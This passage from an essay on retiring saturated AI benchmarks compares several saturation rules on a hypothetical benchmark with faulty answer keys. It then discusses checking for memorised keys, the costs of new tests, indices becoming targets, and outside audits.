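Suppose a benchmark has 500 items, and 20 of them (4%) have wrong answer keys. The best model scores 96% and the next nine score 95%. The table shows what each rule implies.

| Rule | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| San Joaquin and colleagues' criteria | Wrong keys and probable saturation | Correct the keys; retirement is a matter of judgement |
| Reuel and colleagues' life cycle | Scores near the ceiling | Retire or replace |
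| Akhtar and colleagues' significance test | Gap of 1.0 point; more than 12.1 needed by default, or 2.6 if every item counts | Revise, expand or retire |
| Akhtar and colleagues' index | 0.97 by default; 0.56 if every item counts | Very high or moderate saturation |
| Qian and colleagues' DS, top ten models | 0, since no pair is 2 points apart | Useless for ranking these models |
| Qian and colleagues' DS, 11 models spread evenly from 46% to 96% | 0.22 | Just above the "minimal" range |
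| Hudson's weight | About 0.02 | Almost ignore |

(Hudson's weight assumes a top-ten spread of 40 points on the best benchmark, coverage of 0.8 and recency of 0.9.)

The rules largely lead to the same conclusion, that the test can no longer rank the leading models. They differ on whether it is still useful for weaker models, because only the second DS calculation includes any. The checklist is the only rule in the table that deals with the wrong answer keys. The Benchmark Health Index would count the 20 items with wrong keys as headroom.

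The wrong answer keys should be corrected first, because doing so could change the other results. A model that answered every question correctly would score 96% with the current keys, so the leader may already be perfect. If it is, and the second model made only five real errors, correcting the keys would raise their scores to 100% and 99%. The models would then disagree on five items, all in the leader's favour. If they were equally good, all five disagreements would favour the same model about 6% of the time by chance. The test would still be unable to separate them reliably, and a better model could not score higher than the leader.

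But the leader may instead have memorised the answer key, including its 20 errors. In that case it got 460 of the 480 sound items right, and it would score 92% with the corrected key. If the second model made only five real errors, it would score 99%. The order would reverse, and the new gap of 7 points would be more than five standard errors. Someone who retired the test without checking the key would not learn that the leader's score came partly from memory.

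The check would take little work. A strong model that hasn't memorised the answer key misses about 25 items, most of which have wrong keys. Experts could start with the items that several leading models all miss, then rescore the saved answers without running any model again.

If the corrected scores were 100% and 99%, developers should stop using the test to rank leading models. They could still use it to compare small models or to check that a new version hasn't got worse. Anyone who retires a benchmark should therefore state which use has ended.

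### The costs of retirement, and rules as targets

Retiring a test interrupts the record of progress. That is a good reason to archive models' answers and link the old and new tests' scales early, but a weaker reason to keep reporting a saturated test, because scores stuck at 99% no longer show much progress. San Joaquin and colleagues' second sample report, on a smaller version of SWE-bench called Lite, advises users to remove the faulty tasks from old results and recalculate the scores. Evaluators who have the results for each item can make this kind of repair and preserve almost all of the record.

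The cost of new tests is harder to avoid. Adamczewski and Bloom allow $300 per problem, so testing one model on all 68 problems could cost up to $20,400. ARC Prize's result for Astra cost about $26,000. Large companies can easily afford this, but university groups and small developers may not. If everyone dropped the cheaper tests, those that can't would no longer be able to compare their models with the leading ones. Repairing an old test and keeping it for weaker models would help, as would having an outside evaluator pay for the expensive runs.

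Any index that replaced popularity would also become a target. Benchmark makers could raise Hudson's discrimination factor by using fewer items, or Qian and colleagues' DS by making questions harder, without measuring anything better. Reuel and colleagues admit that makers could game their criteria by meeting only the easy ones, but argue that the resulting benchmark would still be better than one that met none. That argument is reasonable for criteria such as documentation and contact details, but not for a formula whose score can be raised by adding noise.

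An outside audit is harder to game because the auditor can inspect the questions directly. In *The Epoch Brief*, Stewart (2026) announced such a programme in October, Benchmark Reviews, in which Epoch AI assesses the quality of AI benchmarks. Epoch AI also makes benchmarks, so it has an interest in how competing benchmarks are rated. Publishing the faulty items with each verdict would let others check its work.
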